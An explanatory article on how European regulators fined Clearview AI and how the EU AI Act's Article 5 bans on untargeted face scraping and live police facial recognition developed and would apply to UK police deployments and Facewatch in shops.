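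Greek officials had not expected Clearview to pay. They considered a reprimand but chose a €20 million fine to show how serious the breaches were, two sources at the authority told Solomon. One official called it a "strategy of name and shame". The strategy may deter companies that want European customers, but it puts little pressure on Clearview, which earns its money from American police forces and immigration officers.

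European authorities have more power over Clearview's users than over the company itself. Sweden's data protection authority found in 2021 that the country's police had used the app unlawfully. The Dutch authority has warned organisations in the Netherlands that they risk large penalties if they use Clearview. Such action can stop European police from using the app, although the British trial ended before any of these fines. It does not remove anyone's face from the database, which police elsewhere can still search.

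Authorities have also tried to put pressure on Clearview in the United States and on its directors. The French authority has reportedly approached the US Federal Trade Commission, which cannot simply collect a French fine but could act if it found that Clearview had broken American law. The Dutch authority confirmed to Solomon that it was investigating whether Clearview's directors could be personally liable, and it has asked lawmakers to consider criminal penalties. Even if the company has nothing to seize in Europe, a director may own property there or want to travel there.

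In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. A criminal complaint asks prosecutors to investigate and is not a charge. Austria treats some data protection breaches as crimes, and prosecutors, unlike data protection authorities, can seek a suspect's arrest.

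## Facial recognition in the EU AI Act

European regulators fined Clearview AI under general data protection law. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has specifically banned the company's method of building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping. The same article bans most live facial recognition by police in public places. The Act does not bind police in Britain, which had left the EU before the European Commission proposed the law. Satariano covered the law from the first draft to the final deal.

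### How the bans changed

Satariano reported in April 2021 that the draft AI Act from the European Commission, the EU's executive, would ban live facial recognition in public places, with exemptions. According to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a legal analysis, the draft's few other bans covered subliminal manipulation, systems that exploit vulnerable groups, and certain kinds of social scoring. The draft did not ban untargeted scraping of facial images.

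Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then had to agree on a text. In June 2021 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor jointly called for a general ban on automated recognition of faces and other human features in public places. Campaign groups such as EDRi and Access Now also pressed for tighter rules.

As in Britain, critics objected that police scan everyone to find one person, and that this may deter protest. In the final Act's preamble, lawmakers accepted these objections and added that officers acting on a live alert have little time to check it. Governments that wanted exceptions argued that some emergencies outweigh those harms. If kidnappers are moving a child by car, or an attacker is escaping through a railway station, a search of recorded footage may come too late.

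On 14 June 2023 Parliament adopted a text without the police exceptions, by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The vote was on the whole Act, so the figures overstate support for this provision. Volpicelli (2023) reported in Politico that the dispute over facial recognition had put the text at risk until the end. Negotiators from all seven political groups had earlier agreed on a full ban, according to EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023), but a political deal between the groups collapsed days before the vote.

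Satariano (2023) reported in *Europeans Take a Major Step Toward Regulating A.I* that questions about exemptions for national security and law enforcement remained after Parliament's vote. Deutsch (2023) wrote for Bloomberg in *EU Parliament Votes to Limit Use of AI* that the full ban would put Parliament at odds with all 27 member states. One of them, Ireland, was planning to give its police facial recognition, and Connolly (2023) called the vote a significant blow to those plans in *ICCL welcomes AI Act vote in European Parliament*.

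In December 2023 the negotiators restored exceptions for the police. The European Parliament's press release on the deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, describes them as narrow exceptions that require a judge's prior approval, are limited in time and place, and apply only to a fixed list of crimes.

| | Proposal, April 2021 | Parliament's text, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live recognition by police in public places | Ban with exceptions | Full ban | Ban with three exceptions |
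| Untargeted scraping | No ban | Ban | Ban |
| Retrospective searches by police | Allowed as "high-risk" | Ban, except for serious crimes with a judge's approval | Allowed as "high-risk", with extra conditions |

Mher Hakobyan of Amnesty International said Parliament had given in to pressure from member states. In *Bloc’s decision to not ban public mass surveillance in AI Act*, he argued that Amnesty's research in New York, Hyderabad and elsewhere showed that no safeguards could prevent the harm from facial recognition. Research from places with different laws cannot show how well the EU's safeguards will work. But campaigners have a practical reason to worry, because cameras are of little use in an emergency unless they are already installed. The Act allows cities to install cameras capable of live facial recognition and restricts only how the police use them.

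### The scraping ban

Article 5(1)(e) bans AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV. Companies may not sell such systems in the EU or put them into service for that purpose, and nobody may use them there. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how the European Commission interprets this and the other bans. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

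The Commission compares untargeted scraping to a vacuum cleaner that takes in as much as it can. A scraper that collects every face it finds is untargeted even if it obeys website owners' requests not to be scraped. The ban does not apply to a scraper that looks only for pictures of a particular criminal, because that search is targeted. The Commission also says a company cannot avoid the ban by scraping one group of people after another until it has the same database that untargeted scraping would have produced.

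The ban has several gaps. It covers faces but not voices, and it applies only if the scraping involves an AI system. Developers may still collect faces to train software, provided they do not use the collection to identify people. The European Commission also considers a service targeted, and so outside the ban, if it takes one picture and searches the internet for matches. Clearview would not fit that description, because it copies and indexes faces before anyone searches for them.

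Another reason Clearview may escape the ban is that the AI Act, unlike the GDPR, does not cover a foreign company just because it monitors people in Europe. The Act applies mainly when the company supplies a system in the EU or when someone uses the system's results there. If Clearview has no EU customers, as it says, it could probably go on collecting images of Europeans' faces for American police without breaching Article 5. A regulator that did find a breach could fine it up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but would have the same trouble collecting the money as the data protection authorities have had.

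### When police may use live recognition

Article 5(1)(h) bans the use of live facial recognition in publicly accessible places for law enforcement. Companies may still sell the software. Shops, stadiums and railway stations count as publicly accessible, even if visitors need a ticket, while prisons and border checkpoints do not. The police may use the technology only when it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

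- to search for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- to locate or identify someone suspected or convicted of a listed offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

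The list has 16 entries, among them murder, rape, drug trafficking and armed robbery. It does not include ordinary theft or burglary.

Even then, Article 5(2) allows the police to use the system only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual". They do not always need a name. In an example from the European Commission, the police know that a terrorist group plans an attack at a certain time and place, but not which member will carry it out. They may look for all the members if they have their biometric data. The police must also limit any operation to a defined area and period, assess its effects on fundamental rights, and register the system in an EU database.

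A judge or an independent administrative authority must approve each use in advance. In an urgent case the police may start without approval, but they must apply for it within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the data and results.

Police can use the exceptions to scan crowds only if their member state has passed a law allowing it. That law may permit some or all of the exceptions and may set stricter conditions, so the same police operation can be legal in one member state and illegal in another.

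### Looser rules for stored images

Article 26(10) of the Act allows retrospective searches if each one is necessary for investigating a specific offence and police seek approval beforehand or within 48 hours. Police do not need approval for the first identification of a possible suspect if they rely on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This exemption covers one of the most common uses, identifying a suspect from a shop's CCTV. The December 2023 press release described retrospective searches as limited to serious crime, but Article 26(10) refers to "a criminal offence".

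The European Commission gives the example of a person who organises a street protest without notifying the authorities, an offence carrying at most six months in prison. Police compare footage from street cameras with photographs on social media. The Act does not ban this search, but the Commission doubts that it would meet the separate test of strict necessity in EU data protection law for the police. It cites *Glukhin v Russia*, a similar case in which the European Court of Human Rights found facial recognition disproportionate.

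The Commission generally treats a search as retrospective once the person has probably left the place where they were filmed. An officer who secretly photographs someone with a phone and immediately searches a database may therefore fall under the stricter rules for live recognition.

The conditions on retrospective searches do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, along with most other duties for high-risk systems. If a product is on the market before 2 December 2027 and its design does not change significantly, public authorities, including police, have until August 2030 to comply. This grace period also covers new copies of the same model, so a police force could buy one in 2028 and still have until August 2030. Data protection law applies in the meantime.

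The 2026 amendment did not change either facial recognition ban. It added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

### Applying the rules to three cases

If EU law applied to the Metropolitan Police, scanning faces from a van on Oxford Street would almost certainly be illegal. The European Commission discusses a very similar case, in which police put cameras on a van outside a football stadium and compare passers-by with a general list of wanted people. The Commission considers this illegal, even though some of those people might be wanted for crimes that justify live recognition, because the list is too unspecific and the police have no information that anyone on it will attend.

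London's watchlists have the same problem. London's police also choose many locations from crime statistics, whereas the Commission says general crime prevention is not a sufficient reason to scan a street. Senior police officers approve the deployments, which would not meet the Act's requirement for approval by a judge or independent authority.

The operation is illegal, but police might be allowed to use the same van and cameras to look for a man wanted for drug trafficking if they had his photograph and good reason to expect him on the street that afternoon. They would also need a national law permitting it and a judge's approval. London's policy already provides for deployments of this kind.

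Suppose Clearview had stopped collecting faces before February 2025 and a European police force searched its existing database using a still from old CCTV footage. The AI Act's scraping ban would not apply, because the European Commission leaves existing databases to data protection law if nobody expands them by further scraping. The ban on live recognition would not apply either, because the search would be retrospective.

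Clearview has not stopped, however. It would probably breach the ban if it supplied its service to a European police force now. It is less clear whether the police would also breach it just by running a search. The ban applies to users as well as suppliers, but the Commission says it is aimed at building databases and that other rules govern identifying someone.

In either case, data protection law would be a more serious obstacle for the police, and Sweden's data protection authority had already enforced it against police use of Clearview. The ban mainly adds to this by making the supplier responsible for how it built the database.

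In June 2023 Satariano and Kashmir Hill described a security officer at a British discount store who uploaded pictures of suspected shoplifters to Facewatch. When one of them next entered a participating shop within a few miles, staff would get an alert on a phone and decide whether to watch the person or ask them to leave. According to the article, as quoted in Slashdot's *Should UK Stores Use Facial Recognition Tech to Fight Shoplifting?*, nearly 400 stores used the service, which cost from £250 a month and kept people on the list for a year.

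Adding someone to a watchlist can do as much harm as a false match. Big Brother Watch's *Orwellian facial recognition technology being used across stores in the UK* retells the article's account of a woman the system flagged while she was buying milk in Bristol. Facewatch told her the software had made a mistake, but its records showed she was on the watchlist over an incident involving £20 of shopping that nobody had contacted her about.

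Sainsbury's, Britain's second-largest supermarket chain, first tried Facewatch in two stores, Courthouse News reported. By July 2026 it was extending the service to 150, according to the OECD's *Sainsbury's Facial Recognition AI Misidentifies Shopper During Crime Prevention Rollout* (2026), which also records that a store had ejected an innocent customer.

Neither of the AI Act's bans would stop a European shop from doing the same. The shop adds pictures of particular suspects, so it is not scraping faces indiscriminately, and it acts for itself rather than for the police. The European Commission says a shopping centre may use live recognition to look for shoplifters on its own account, but not if the police have entrusted it with the task. The Act is stricter with the police, who could not use the cameras to find the same shoplifter themselves because shoplifting is not on its list of serious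 crimes.

The GDPR prohibits much of the facial recognition in shops that the AI Act does not ban. The Dutch data protection authority warned a supermarket that it could not scan customers to prevent theft, because it had neither their explicit consent nor a law allowing the scans for a substantial public interest. Shoppers do not give explicit consent by walking past a sign at the door. Unless national law provides another basis, a Facewatch system in an EU shop would probably be illegal under the GDPR.

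### Did the earlier cases shape the Act?

The evidence of influence on the AI Act is strongest for Clearview. Satariano's June 2023 article linked the planned scraping ban to the company, whose scraping had drawn scrutiny, but did not show why legislators wanted the ban. A resolution on AI in criminal justice, which Parliament passed in October 2021, is better evidence. It named Clearview, expressed great concern about police use of its database and called for a ban on police use of private facial recognition databases. The resolution was non-binding and separate from the AI Act, but Parliament passed it after the Commission had drafted the Act without a scraping ban and before Parliament's own text included one.

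Parliament's resolution came after Hill's investigation and the complaints in five countries, but before Italy imposed the first of the large fines. This also suggests that something other than the fines first brought Clearview to Parliament's attention. The fines may still have helped by showing that data protection authorities already considered the practice illegal. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, describes the ban as consistent with earlier GDPR cases.

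An example in the Commission's guidelines also seems to be based on Clearview. It describes an unnamed company that scrapes faces from Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and Venmo, then stores and searches them much as Clearview does. The guidelines came out after the Act became law, so they show how officials understood the ban, not why legislators adopted it.

The British link is weaker. The Commission's example of the van outside the stadium resembles the Welsh deployments, including a watchlist that covers people of possible interest for intelligence purposes. The Commission may have had South Wales in mind, but the example mentions no country or case and, again, came after the law.

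Britain and the EU seem to have held parallel debates on facial recognition, and British campaigners drew on the European one. A month after the European Parliament voted for a full ban, Big Brother Watch's *Shops keeping secretive facial recognition watchlists* (2023) contrasted that ban with the "sharp growth" of live facial recognition in the UK. The ban was then only Parliament's negotiating position, which lasted until December.
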